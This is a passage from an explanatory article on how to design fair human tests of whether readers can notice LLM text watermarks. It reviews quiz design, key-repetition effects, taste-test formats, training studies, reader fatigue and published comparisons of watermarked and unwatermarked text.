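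If the watermark is non-distortionary, even a reader who recognises machine prose perfectly and always picks the most machine-like of the three passages will score at chance. A chance score therefore doesn't show that people can't recognise AI writing.

The opposite mistake is to compare watermarked AI answers with human ones. With passages like those in the human-or-machine quiz, readers could score 64% even if none of the passages contained a watermark.

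A quiz can also miss a real effect if readers use different strategies. Suppose a distortionary watermark makes a passage slightly smoother, so that it is the smoothest of three 43% of the time and the roughest only 24% of the time. If half the readers pick the smoothest passage and half pick the roughest, their average score is about 33%, which is about what guessing would give. The instructions should therefore say that the same model wrote every passage, and that readers are not being asked to judge quality or spot an AI-like style. It also helps to ask readers what they looked for, and to ask a separate group the question about quality.

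### Preparing the passages

Suitable prompts leave the model a real choice of words, because the watermark can act only where that choice exists. Dathathri and colleagues used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, as did Sander and colleagues. Factual questions with short answers are unsuitable. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B each trivia question ten times without a watermark, and all ten short answers were identical for 36% of the questions. A three-option item built from such a question would often show the reader the same text three times.

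The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. Chang and colleagues measured the average entropy per token in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The base version of Llama-3-8B had about 3.5 bits on both writing tasks, while the version trained to follow instructions had 1.6 on one and 1.3 on the other. A watermark therefore has much more freedom to influence the choice of tokens in a base model than in a chatbot, so results from a base model may not apply to chatbots.

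The passages need to be long enough for the detector to find the watermark, and the experimenter should check that it does. Sander and colleagues asked for answers of 50 to 150 words, a comfortable length to read, but their detector found the watermark in only 53.6% of the English answers, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If annotators saw no difference in the other 46%, that may only mean the watermark was faint. Longer passages help, though even 400 tokens were often too few in the SynthID-Text experiments by Nemecek and colleagues.

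It is safer to run a pilot, settle on prompts and a length that usually give a detectable watermark, and then generate new answers and keep them all than to keep only the watermarked passages that score well. Selecting by score creates a new cue, because the highest-scoring passages tend to be those in which the model had the most freedom, so their wording will be more varied than that of the unwatermarked answers beside them. The tester should publish the detector's score for every passage, watermarked or not. Google's public detector is too coarse for this because it only sorts texts into watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

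The passages in each item should match in everything except the watermark. Sander and colleagues did this well by generating both answers with the same model at the same temperature, and using the same instruction for both, which asked for natural prose without bullet points, headers or other formatting. The English answers averaged 124 tokens with the watermark and 121 without. Chang and colleagues' watermark inserts words, which lengthens the text, so they regenerated the unwatermarked answers to bring the lengths closer together.

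Some answers will still be faulty. In the Japanese part of Sander and colleagues' data, 9.0% of the watermarked answers and 7.8% of the unwatermarked ones were in the wrong script. The tester needs a rule for such cases before seeing any answers, such as replacing the whole set if any answer in it is a refusal or much longer than the others. Replacing only the faulty answer would filter one group, watermarked or unwatermarked, more heavily if that group failed more often.

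Apart from that rule, a quiz should use whatever the model produces. People who choose passages by hand tend to pick ones that seem interesting or avoid watermarked ones that look odd, and either habit changes the result. Generating new answers costs little. Goedecke paid about two dollars for the computing behind all thirty answers in the quiz.

Many prompts are better than ten because a single odd answer then affects the result less. Several keys are better than one because the non-distortionary guarantee is an average over keys. When Sander and colleagues tested a model on a set of programming problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across five keys, compared with 0.9 across five ordinary random seeds. The standard deviation across keys fell to 0.7 when the software skipped the watermark at repeated contexts. Each figure is rough because it comes from only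 five runs, but the results are a reason not to base a whole test on one key. Sander and colleagues used a single fixed key in their comparison of 6,000 answer pairs.

Finally, put the watermarked passage in a new random position for every reader, which removes the option-A fault in the original quiz.

### Patterns that look like clues

Readers who cannot detect a watermark will judge by other features of the text. The commenter who based their answers to Goedecke's quiz on shared opening sentences scored 2 out of 10 and suspected trickery. That score could easily be chance, since about 30% of people who guess score 2 or less.

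In nearly every set, two of the three answers share a longer opening with each other than with the third, purely by chance. Suppose three independent answers begin identically until the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The chance that two answers take one word and the third takes the other is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.63. If all three take the same word, they continue together to the next choice, where they may split. The simplest remedy is to tell readers in advance that shared openings are normal.

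Differences in length and formatting are more dangerous because they can be systematic. Readers may choose an answer just because it is visibly shorter or is the only one with a heading. This only adds noise if it happens at random, but if it goes with the watermark, readers can score above chance without noticing anything about the wording. Code may have this problem. Sander and colleagues found programs that failed their tests only in the watermarked version, because the model had left out a line that loads a standard library component. The watermark may not be the cause, since the difference in accuracy was within the range they saw from changing seeds and keys. But readers can easily see a missing first line, so a tester should count how often it occurs on each side.

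### When repetition becomes a real clue

Similarity between answers can also be evidence of a watermark if readers see several watermarked answers to the same prompt. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between preserving the model's distribution for a single answer and preserving it across a collection of answers. They prove that when the same key and context recur, no detectable watermark can exactly preserve the distribution across the collection.

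The effect is strongest for Gumbel-max, which always picks the same next token given the same key and preceding tokens. Two answers to the same prompt can differ only after a context repeats within the answer, when the software switches to ordinary random sampling.

Guo and colleagues measured the result with the default watermark in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They generated ten answers to each question with one key.

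| Task | All ten identical, watermarked | All ten identical, unwatermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 99.9% | 36% |
| Trivia, reasoning first | 88% | 2% |
| School maths, worked solution | 8% | 0% |
| School maths, in a fixed data format | 23% | 0% |

Anyone shown ten such trivia answers would almost certainly notice the repetition. The worked maths solutions are longer and much less often identical, but these figures count only perfect copies, and two answers may still share a long opening. SynthID-Text leaves some randomness in the choice, so the effect should be weaker there. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off. A watermark that is as detectable as possible and only has to preserve the probabilities on average must give the same text every time for a fixed prompt. Schemes that limit the distortion for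 each key, like the red-green watermark, keep more variety but lose some quality.

A tester can avoid the problem by using each prompt once and including only one watermarked answer to it, so that the reader never sees the same key applied twice to the same starting point. The prompts should also not make the answers follow a common template, because Guo and colleagues found that a stock phrase just before the answer can make watermarked texts match again even after they have diverged. A tester who wants to study variety itself should show readers ten watermarked answers beside ten unwatermarked ones and ask which group is more repetitive.

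### Formats from taste and listening tests

Food and audio researchers have tested for barely noticeable differences for decades. Their test formats are a good starting point for a better quiz, though all of them need some adjustment for text.

| Format | Usual procedure | Chance level | Difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle test | Taste three samples, two of them the same, and pick the odd one out | 1/3 | No two independent answers are the same |
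| Three options, named target | Pick the sample with a stated property, such as the sweetest | 1/3 | Readers don't know what property a watermark has |
| ABX | Hear A and B, then decide which of them X is | 1/2 | An exact copy can be matched letter by letter |
| ITU-R BS.1116 | Grade two clips against a known original, one of them a hidden copy of it | No fixed chance level; compare the two grades | A watermarked answer usually has no original |

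In a triangle test of beer, two of the three cups hold the same beer and taste nearly alike, so any clear difference points to the third. But two unwatermarked answers to the same prompt can differ more from each other than either does from the watermarked one, so readers asked for the odd one out would reasonably choose the passage with a different example or ending. The usual design also causes a problem because half of its trials use two treated samples and one untreated. Under a single key, those trials would put two watermarked answers to one prompt side by side and give readers the repetition clue.

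Naming the target makes a test more sensitive if people know what to look for. In the standard statistical model of these tests, suppose the treatment shifts some sensation by one standard deviation of its normal variation. Someone who knows which sensation to look for and which way it shifts picks the right sample of three about 63% of the time. Someone looking for the odd one out is right about 42% of the time, and chance is one third for both. Goedecke's quiz named its target, but "watermarked" does not tell a newcomer what to look for, so its visitors probably did not have the full advantage. Examples and practice rounds might give readers that advantage.

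An ABX test does provide examples. A is labelled as watermarked and B as unwatermarked, and the reader decides which of the two X resembles. For text, X has to be a new answer, and it should respond to a different prompt from A. If the prompts were the same, the shared key could make X a near copy of A, and the reader would be recognising the repetition instead of the watermark. The reader also has to study three passages and has a 50% chance of guessing right, so each answer provides less evidence than a choice among three.

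BS.1116 is an International Telecommunication Union recommendation for judging small flaws in high-quality audio. The listener hears the labelled original, then two unlabelled clips, one the original again and the other the processed version. The listener grades both clips from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying), and the researchers subtract one grade from the other. The grades measure how much a flaw bothers people as well as whether they notice it. This method could work for POSTMARK, where an original exists, although readers could identify the hidden copy by comparing the words and would then be grading only the edits. It does not fit SynthID-Text, because the unwatermarked answer is a different text. BS.1116 is more useful as a guide to preparing participants, since it expects researchers to train listeners beforehand and screen them for the ability to hear small differences.

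### A worked item

To test whether readers can spot watermarked text, the most practical format is to show them one watermarked answer and two unwatermarked ones and ask which is watermarked. An example prompt is "Why does bread rise? Explain it to an adult who has never baked." The question has a settled answer that can be worded in many ways.

The tester adds an instruction to write about 300 words of plain prose without headings or lists, and generates three answers with the same open model at the same temperature, each with its own random seed. For one of them, SynthID-Text is on in its non-distortionary configuration, with one of five keys. The answers might begin as follows (these are invented):

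- Bread rises because yeast eats the sugar in the dough and gives off gas.
- Bread rises because yeast feeds on the sugar in the dough and gives off gas.
- Bread rises because yeast eats the sugar in the dough and releases a gas.

These openings share most of their words and diverge at different points, as three independent answers normally would, so the tester leaves them alone. The tester decided beforehand to replace any set in which an answer had fewer than 270 or more than 330 words, contained formatting, or was a refusal, and this set has no such answer.

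Then the tester runs the detector on all three. By the same rough calculation used for the 0.5307 score in Goedecke's quiz, only about one in a hundred unwatermarked 400-token passages would average above 0.511. Suppose the three averages are 0.502, 0.516 and 0.497. The watermark in the second answer is then detectable but not overwhelming. If that answer had scored 0.505, the tester would still keep the item in the test and include the low score in the published table.

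Each reader sees the passages in a new random order, with this instruction: "The same AI model wrote all three passages in answer to the same question. It used a hidden text watermark in one of them. Which one? If you cannot tell, guess." The site records the order and the choice so the tester can separate position bias from recognition. A full test might have sixty prompts, twelve for each key, and each reader would get a few at random.

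A tester can adapt the same prompt to two of the other questions. To ask which answer is better, the tester drops one of the unwatermarked passages, allows ties and doesn't mention a watermark. To ask which text an AI wrote, the tester needs a person to explain in about 300 words why bread rises, and can leave the watermark off.

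## Practice, feedback and fatigue during the test

Some people who took Goedecke's quiz wanted a result after every question, but others objected that this would spoil the measurement. One commenter in gfysfm's thread suggested that noticing a watermark may be a skill, which people would not have time to learn in a quiz without practice. The commenter proposed practice rounds with quick feedback before the scored questions, with more rounds for harder tasks.

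An untrained test measures what people notice without preparation, which is how nearly everyone meets watermarked text, while a training test measures whether people can learn to notice the watermark. If readers score at chance on an untrained test, an editor who had studied fifty labelled examples might still do better.

A training test needs a practice phase with feedback, followed by new passages without feedback, and only the new passages count towards the result. It also needs a comparison group that reads the same practice passages but never learns the answers, because people may improve just by getting used to the task.

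### Problems with feedback on every question

Feedback can cause problems, but it can't affect the answer it follows, since the reader has already given it. If the passages contain no cue, the reader's chance of being right stays at one third throughout the test.

The most serious problem with feedback is that it changes who finishes. If everyone guessed, and anyone who got the first three questions wrong gave up, about 30% of people would leave. The rest would average 3.75 out of ten instead of the 3.33 expected by chance, which would look like skill. Goedecke counted only visitors who reached a results page, so the quiz would have been open to this bias. A tester can avoid it by saving each answer as the reader gives it, then dividing the number of right answers by the total number of answers, including those from people who quit.

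Readers who get feedback also learn any accidental cue in the material. The answer key in the first version of the quiz had too many As, so readers who saw their results as they went could have learned to press A, and the average score might have climbed towards 6. They could also learn that the watermarked passage tends to be shorter.

If the correct answers are split four, three and three among the letters, an alert reader can work out by counting which letters are left. Choosing the position of the correct answer at random, independently for each question, prevents this.

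### What practice does for spotting AI writing

The evidence on practice comes from tests in which people try to tell AI writing from human writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues directly compared feedback with no feedback. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue passages from a varied collection of Czech writing in the same style, then trimmed the AI continuation and the real one to about 100 words each. Each of 254 native speakers saw 17 pairs and said which text a person had written. One randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they were right, while the other learned only at the end. Nobody received hints about what to look for.

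The readers who received feedback became significantly more accurate. The experiment had no final round without feedback, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts once the feedback stops.

Feedback also changed people's confidence. Many participants began with wrong ideas about how rigid or readable AI text would be, and those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most sure. Feedback largely removed this pattern.

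These readers learned to recognize AI style rather than a watermark. The researchers ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so a scheme like SynthID-Text would have had no alternative tokens to choose from.

Brief lessons have done little to help readers recognize machine-written text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, using text from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Untrained readers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Written instructions brought this to 52%, three practice texts with answers and explanations to 55%, and three practice pairs of one human and one machine text to 53%. Only the 55% was reliably better than no training, and that gain was too small to confirm for stories, news or recipes separately. The three practice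 texts raised confidence more than accuracy, as the share of answers calling a text "definitely" human or machine rose from about 50% to about 65%.

In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues gave people far more practice. Players of their online game read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to identify where it switched from human-written to model-generated text, usually from a version of GPT-2. The game revealed the answer after each round. The players were students in two sections of a university course. One section earned a fixed amount of extra credit for playing, and its scores did not improve with practice. Scores improved in the other section, where students received a detailed guide to the errors models make and earned credit in proportion to their points.

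Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough. The experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive. The second section also played about three times as many rounds per person (148 versus 46), so any learning had more time to appear.

A newer experiment, *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026), found no effect of training. In it, 252 people in Britain read replies to health questions, written either by a doctor on Reddit or by ChatGPT. Everyone first judged three practice replies. Half the participants then learned whether they had been right and read notes on typical features of AI writing, such as repeating details from the question. The design is a good model for a watermark test because the comparison group did the same practice and the practice questions covered different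 health conditions from the test.

The test had only three replies per person, though, which gives about 380 answers in each group. That is enough to reliably detect a gain of about ten percentage points, but not the five-point gain that Clark and colleagues found. The topic mattered more than the training. People got about two of three right for advice on back pain and 1.4 of three for advice on diabetes.

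Training can work quickly when the material has clear flaws. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), half an hour of training raised analysts' accuracy at telling real from AI-generated images by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They also mistook fewer real images for fakes, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

The studies differ in language, model and task, so it is hard to say how much practice is enough, though three examples seem too few. It is also risky to treat all "untrained" readers alike, since Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that frequent users detect AI text well without any lessons. A tester should ask readers how often they use a chatbot for writing.

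### Which watermarks readers could learn to notice

Feedback helps only if something recurs from one labelled passage to the next. Whether anything does depends on the watermark.

| Watermark | What recurs between passages | Expected effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-distortionary, new key for each passage | Nothing | None on accuracy; confidence should fall |
| SynthID-Text, non-distortionary, one key | Preferences after particular four-token sequences, which seldom come up twice | None that a person could achieve |
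| Red-green, list depends on the previous token | Which words tend to follow which; at a strong boost, clumsy wording | Little at a weak boost, possibly a lot at a strong one |
| Red-green, one fixed list | The same favoured words in every passage | Some, while the key stays the same |

The second row differs from the first only in theory. Knowing that certain passages were watermarked with the same key gives some information about that key. A program with enough examples could use this information, but a person who has read twenty passages on twenty subjects could not.

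Readers could learn the most from a fixed green list. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and a boost of δ = 2, an unlikely green word becomes up to about 2.8 times as likely when the model has many plausible next words. A word that normally appears in one passage out of five could then appear in almost half the watermarked ones. A reader who knew only that word, chose the passage containing it and guessed when it didn't help would be right about half the time when choosing among three passages. The real advantage would be smaller because chatbots seldom have that many plausible next words.

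Finding the word is harder than using it. A reader testing a theory learns only whether each answer was right, and a useless theory gives the right answer a third of the time. A cue that works half the time needs about 30 questions to score two standard errors above chance, and one that works 36% of the time needs about 1,250. Practice therefore can't teach readers a very faint cue, even a real one, in a test of reasonable length. The slight tilt towards less likely words in SynthID-Text's distortionary mode is probably too faint to learn this way.

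If a watermark leaves no cue for readers to notice, feedback may still help them judge their own ability more accurately. A reader who was confident but wrong on question 2, and again on question 5, has reason to doubt the signs they were using. The theory predicts that practice would lower readers' confidence and leave their accuracy at one third, so a training test should record both.

If the test is meant to show whether people can learn to notice a type of watermark in general, the practice and test passages should use different watermark keys. They should share a key when the test is about a product that uses one key for everything, because its regular users always see text made with that key.

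### How many questions before readers tire

Readers tire during long tests, but it is hard to say when. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news texts on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Participants did not rate human and machine texts differently overall. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly called texts fake.

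Those numbers are rough for several reasons. About 98% of the texts were machine-generated, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The early improvement could also come from participants answering "machine" more often. Half the participants judged twelve texts or fewer, and at least three quarters stopped by the 22nd, so the decline after 30 comes from a small group who chose to continue. The paper also says that each of 1,054 people judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

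A watermark test is more tiring per question because the passages have to be long. Ten questions with three 300-word passages each come to 9,000 words, or 36 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Milička and colleagues' participants read about 3,400 words in their 17 pairs. For a test without training, five or six questions per person is more realistic, with more readers to make up for the fewer answers from each. A test with eight practice questions and six real ones takes about 50 minutes, so it is better split over two days.

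The questions should come in a different order for each reader. Otherwise, if many readers get a late question wrong, the tester can't tell whether the question was hard or the readers were tired.

### Getting people to read

Effort affects scores. Players in Dugan and colleagues' game scored more points when they took longer over a round, and they got faster as they played. Paying a bonus for right answers gives people a reason to read carefully. With a non-distortionary watermark, people win the bonus by chance, which does no harm, but the bonus also gives them a reason to look for outside help.

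Survey respondents can now easily get help from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and found signs of chatbot-written answers in fewer than 10% of responses on the recruitment site Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. Chatbots also pass the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree". Asking respondents not to use AI reduced suspected use to zero on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the data worse.

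Readers could cheat on a multiple-choice test by asking a chatbot. They have nothing to paste into the test, so the tester should log when they copy a passage or switch tabs. A chatbot can't recognise a non-distortionary watermark without the key, so cheating would not raise the scores, but the tester would be measuring software instead of readers.

Careless answers leave different traces:

| What the reader does | What appears in the data | What the tester can do |
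|---|---|---|
| Presses the same option to the end | A long run of one letter | Randomise positions; set a rule for runs in advance |
| Misses the third option | One letter never chosen | State the number of options in every question |
| Selects an answer while scrolling | An answer within a second or two | Add a separate button to confirm |
| Skims | Times too short for the length of the text | Ask what a passage was about |
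| Quits | No answers after some point | Save each answer at once |
| Copies passages into a chatbot | Copying and tab switches | Ask people not to; choose the recruitment site with care |
| Tires | Later answers quicker and less accurate than early ones | Use fewer questions |

Milička and colleagues used an attention check that is easy to copy. After three of the pairs, participants had to say what the texts had been about. For a pair about the Gobi Desert, the choices were education, Czech history, desert and libraries. The researchers used the answers only to filter out inattentive participants, and the question does not test the skill under study.

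Rules for runs of identical answers need more care. Dugan and colleagues noticed that some players kept choosing the last possible answer, which earned points and let them skip a question about their reasons. They deleted every run of five or more identical answers, which affected 61 of 241 players. This was safe because their game had ten possible answers per round, so such runs almost never happen by accident. In a ten-question quiz with three options, about 5% of people who guess honestly will give five or more identical answers in a row. Ten identical answers are much better evidence that someone isn't answering honestly, since honest guessing produces them in about one quiz in 20,000.

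The tester should set the rules for excluding participants before seeing any scores, and those rules should not depend on whether the answers were right. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants, partly for explanations that were vague or did not match the rating. At that rate, a small change in the criteria could move the average score, especially if the person applying them knows the correct answers.

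Even after careful exclusions, the remaining readers may not be able to notice any difference, so the test needs positive controls, which are items with a difference known to be noticeable. In Dugan and colleagues' game, 100 rounds switched to an unrelated news article partway through. The researchers expected these rounds to be trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. A watermark test could include a few passages with a red-green boost so strong that pilot readers reliably picked them out. If the main group misses those too, a chance score on the other questions is weak evidence about the watermark.

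Controls of this kind can also serve as an entry test. Participants in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how confidently scientific claims are worded, had to agree with the majority view on at least four of five examples before they could continue. Using ordinary watermarked passages for such a test would be a mistake, because with three options about 4.5% of people who guess would get at least four of five right, and they would then score at chance on the main test.

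### "Cannot tell" and confidence ratings

Tired readers want a way to say they don't know, but a "cannot tell" button makes scores hard to compare. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, for example, readers could call a text a mixture of human and AI writing, and they did so for 12 of 30 texts written entirely by people. They took 13 of the remaining 18 for AI, an error rate of 72%. The rate falls to 43% if the 12 "mixture" answers count as correct and rises to 83% if they count as errors.

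It is better to make everyone choose a passage and then ask how sure they are, for example "guessing", "fairly sure" or "certain". The rating captures the information that a "cannot tell" button would.

Confidence ratings can also reveal an ability that is hard to see in the average score. Suppose readers recognise the watermark in one question out of twenty and guess on the rest. They would be right about 37% of the time, which in a small test is hard to distinguish from the 33% expected from guessing. If they know when they have recognised it, nearly all their "certain" answers will be correct. If only a third of those answers are correct, the readers' confidence is unrelated to the watermark.

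## Studies in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked text

Goedecke's quiz asked people which text was watermarked. Researchers who show readers both kinds of text usually ask which is better, to learn whether the watermark harms the writing. Even these studies are uncommon. A table in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists fourteen algorithms that researchers had tested on text completion with perplexity, and shows a test on human readers for only two. Some tests have readers compare only watermarked versions. In *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers chose the best of several watermarked versions by how well each kept the meaning, facts, grammar and style of the original. Their choices can't show whether readers would notice any of the watermarks.

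### What a preference reveals about perception

If readers see pairs of texts in random order and keep choosing the unwatermarked one, they must be reacting to something that goes with the watermark, even if they can't name it. If they choose both kinds equally often, they may have noticed no difference, or noticed one and disagreed about whether it was an improvement.

A simple model shows how much a preference can hide. Let the watermark sway the reader's choice in a share $d$ of pairs, while the other pairs split evenly. Let $w$ be the share of swayed choices that go to the watermarked text. The watermarked text then wins

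$$\frac{1-d}{2} + d\,w$$

of all choices. If the swayed readers are evenly divided, $w$ is one half and the result is 50% however large $d$ is. If they all dislike the effect, the result is $(1-d)/2$. A watermarked text that wins 40% of the time has therefore swayed at least 20% of choices, and more if some readers liked the effect.

Ties also need careful interpretation, because a rater who calls two answers equally good may still notice that they differ, for instance in the examples they use.

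### Non-distortionary watermarks

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini users' queries to a model with SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary configuration, and an equal number to the model without it. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down as usual. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

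The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are both shares of the feedback users gave, so they add up to 100% and amount to a single result. The gap between 0.01 and 0.02 is presumably due to rounding. There were also presumably far fewer clicks than the 20 million responses. If users clicked on 1% of responses and 80% of the clicks were thumbs-up, each version would have about 100,000 clicks, and the difference between the two thumbs-up rates would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points.

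That margin is small enough to detect a serious fault, but a subtler one could go unnoticed. If the watermark ruined one response in a hundred, so that a thumbs-up became a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rate would fall by 0.8 points. If it put a clumsy phrase into one response in ten, and one in fifty of the users who would have clicked thumbs-up on such a response clicked thumbs-down instead, the rate would fall by only 0.16 points.

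Thumbs ratings are also a crude measure for other reasons. People click mostly because an answer was useful or wrong, and they see one response at a time, with nothing to compare it to. Queries that call for code or a short fact also dilute any effect on prose.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which the open model Gemma 7B-IT answered 3,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" with and without a watermark. Raters compared the two answers side by side on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not the analysis included ties. The researchers published the answers and ratings.

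Sander and colleagues ran a larger test of this type with TextSeal. TextSeal is a form of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, so the same prompt does not always give the same answer. The open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 6,000 questions in five languages, with and without the watermark. Three raters judged each pair of answers. All had postgraduate education, native-level fluency and at least two years of experience. Each chose from four options, two of them ties, and the majority decided the result.

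| Language | Watermarked preferred | Unwatermarked preferred | Tie | Watermarked share without ties | Detector found the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 | 45.9% | 53.6% |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 | 52.6% | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 | 53.2% | 79.5% |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 | 52.4% | 51.0% |
| **All** | **643** | **620** | **4,737** | **50.9%** | **63.3%** |

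Raters showed no significant preference in any language. An equivalence test also put the overall difference, as a share of all pairs, within five percentage points, though Arabic narrowly missed that limit on its own. The last two columns allow another check, because if the watermark harmed the writing, raters should have liked the watermarked answers least where the watermark was strongest. It was strongest in Arabic and Chinese, where the watermarked answers won slightly more often than they lost.

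The 79% of pairs that ended in a tie are weaker evidence than they seem. In 706 of them, the three raters gave three different answers, which the researchers counted as a tie. Only two of the four options were ties, so at least one rater in each of those pairs preferred a side. Majority voting can also hide raters who notice the watermark's effect, because if only one in three could see it, the other two would usually outvote that rater. The raters often disagreed about quality in general, too. All three chose the same option for 54% of the English pairs but only 17% of the Japanese ones.

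Ties also leave less evidence about preference. If the raters in the SynthID-Text comparison had called ties as often as Meta's did, only about 630 of the 3,000 pairs would have had a winner. The comparison would then usually have failed to detect a true preference of 53 to 47 against the watermark.

It is unclear whether raters in the TextSeal study saw watermarked answers. Sander and colleagues write in an appendix that they applied the watermark to the reasoning trace, which the model writes before its answer. They presumably watermarked the answer too, since they describe the questions as answered with and without the watermark. If they watermarked only the trace, the raters compared two unwatermarked answers, and the many ties would be unsurprising.

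### Watermarks that favour some words

A much smaller study provides the clearest sign that readers can react to a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed nine computer science graduate students pairs of answers to questions and asked them to choose "the best response of the two", with no option for a tie. The open chatbot Vicuna wrote both answers in each pair, one of them with a red-green watermark that made a quarter of the vocabulary green and used a boost of δ = 4. The students chose the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings and the watermarked one in 68 (38.4%).

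If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 400 tries. The 95% range for the watermarked answer's share is roughly 31% to 46%. Both calculations treat the ratings as independent, although each student gave about twenty, so one or two people with unusual tastes could have shifted the total. By the formula above, the watermark swayed at least 23% of the choices.

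Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this watermark "very strong". A boost of 4 multiplies a green token's weight by about 55. In the weather example from the first section, the model would choose a green "grey" over a red "overcast" 97% of the time, although it prefers "overcast" without the watermark. The researchers used δ = 2 in most of their other experiments, but Vicuna's word choices were more predictable than the base model's, so it needed a higher boost to carry a strong watermark.

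They also chose the pairs to make a difference easier to see. They kept 205 of the 2,758 questions, those for which both answers were longer than 200 tokens, the lengths differed by at most 50 tokens, and the watermarked answer scored above z = 4. The result therefore applies to strongly watermarked answers, and we can't infer from it how readers would react to a boost of 2 or to a typical mixture of strong and weak passages.

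In *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), evaluators rated one text at a time on a five-point scale. The paper's watermark is a red-green variant that picks its green words to suit the topic. On the older open model OPT-6.7B, watermarked texts scored 0.12 to 0.28 points lower than unwatermarked ones on fluency, coherence, grammar, variety of vocabulary and overall quality. On a second model, they scored lower only in fluency, by 0.02, and slightly higher in vocabulary and overall quality. The researchers attributed the difference between the models to their vocabulary sizes.

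Ratings of single texts are less sensitive than side-by-side comparisons. A strict rater and a generous one may differ by a whole point on the same text, so a 0.2-point gap between watermarked and unwatermarked text is hard to detect unless each rater scores many texts of both kinds. A gap that small could also mean that readers notice nothing in most passages and a clear fault in a few.

### Finding the inserted words

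In a word-spotting test by Chang and colleagues, two annotators found only 3% of the words that POSTMARK had inserted. But readers who can't locate a watermark might still be able to tell which of two texts has it.

The annotators highlighted an average of 3.45 words in each watermarked text and 2.2 in each unwatermarked one. They weren't asked to identify the watermarked texts, but these counts suggest that they could have done better than guessing. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events usually do, the watermarked text in a pair would have more highlighted words about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This estimate is rough because the study had only 20 texts of each kind and two annotators.

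The method gives readers more to notice than single words, because the rewriting sometimes adds whole phrases or sentences. A sentence about a mountain with little rain gained the words "as if it wears an armor of resilience", and another text gained a full sentence praising a character's planning. A reader could find the first addition overwrought without suspecting that "armor" or "resilience" came from a list. Someone choosing between two texts could also judge by a general impression of padding, which word-by-word scoring would miss.

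Chang and colleagues ran the test because an attacker who could find the inserted words could delete them. The low score is good evidence that this attack would fail, but much weaker evidence that readers can't notice the watermark.

The same annotators compared 20 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked GPT-4 texts at each of two settings, in which the inserted words numbered 6% or 12% of the original word count. At both settings, they judged the watermarked text at least as good most of the time, and inserting fewer words improved coherence in particular. Chang and colleagues contrast this with the 38.4% in the red-green study.

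The two figures measure different things because "at least as good" includes ties, whereas the students in the red-green study could not choose a tie. For example, if annotators called 30% of pairs a tie, preferred the watermarked text in 25% and preferred the unwatermarked text in 45%, the watermarked text would be at least as good in 55% of pairs. But it would be preferred in only 36% of the pairs that were not ties, slightly less than in the red-green study.

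### AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to choose between the texts instead. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, Singh and Zou (2023) had the base model Llama-2-7B continue 1,003 openings from encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, with and without a red-green watermark (γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, as in the student study). GPT-3.5-Turbo, which saw the two texts in random order, preferred the unwatermarked text 67.4% of the time and the watermarked text 25.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

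The judge scored each text on seven qualities. It gave the watermarked texts lower marks mainly for coherence, depth and use of examples, and rated accuracy equal in more than half the pairs. GPT-4, which judged 200 of the news stories, preferred the unwatermarked version 75% of the time. The preference for unwatermarked text grew as Singh and Zou increased the boost. At δ = 2 the detector could still find the watermark, but the judge had difficulty telling the texts apart.

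Chang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge 100 pairs for each combination of model and watermark. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the watermarked text or called a tie.

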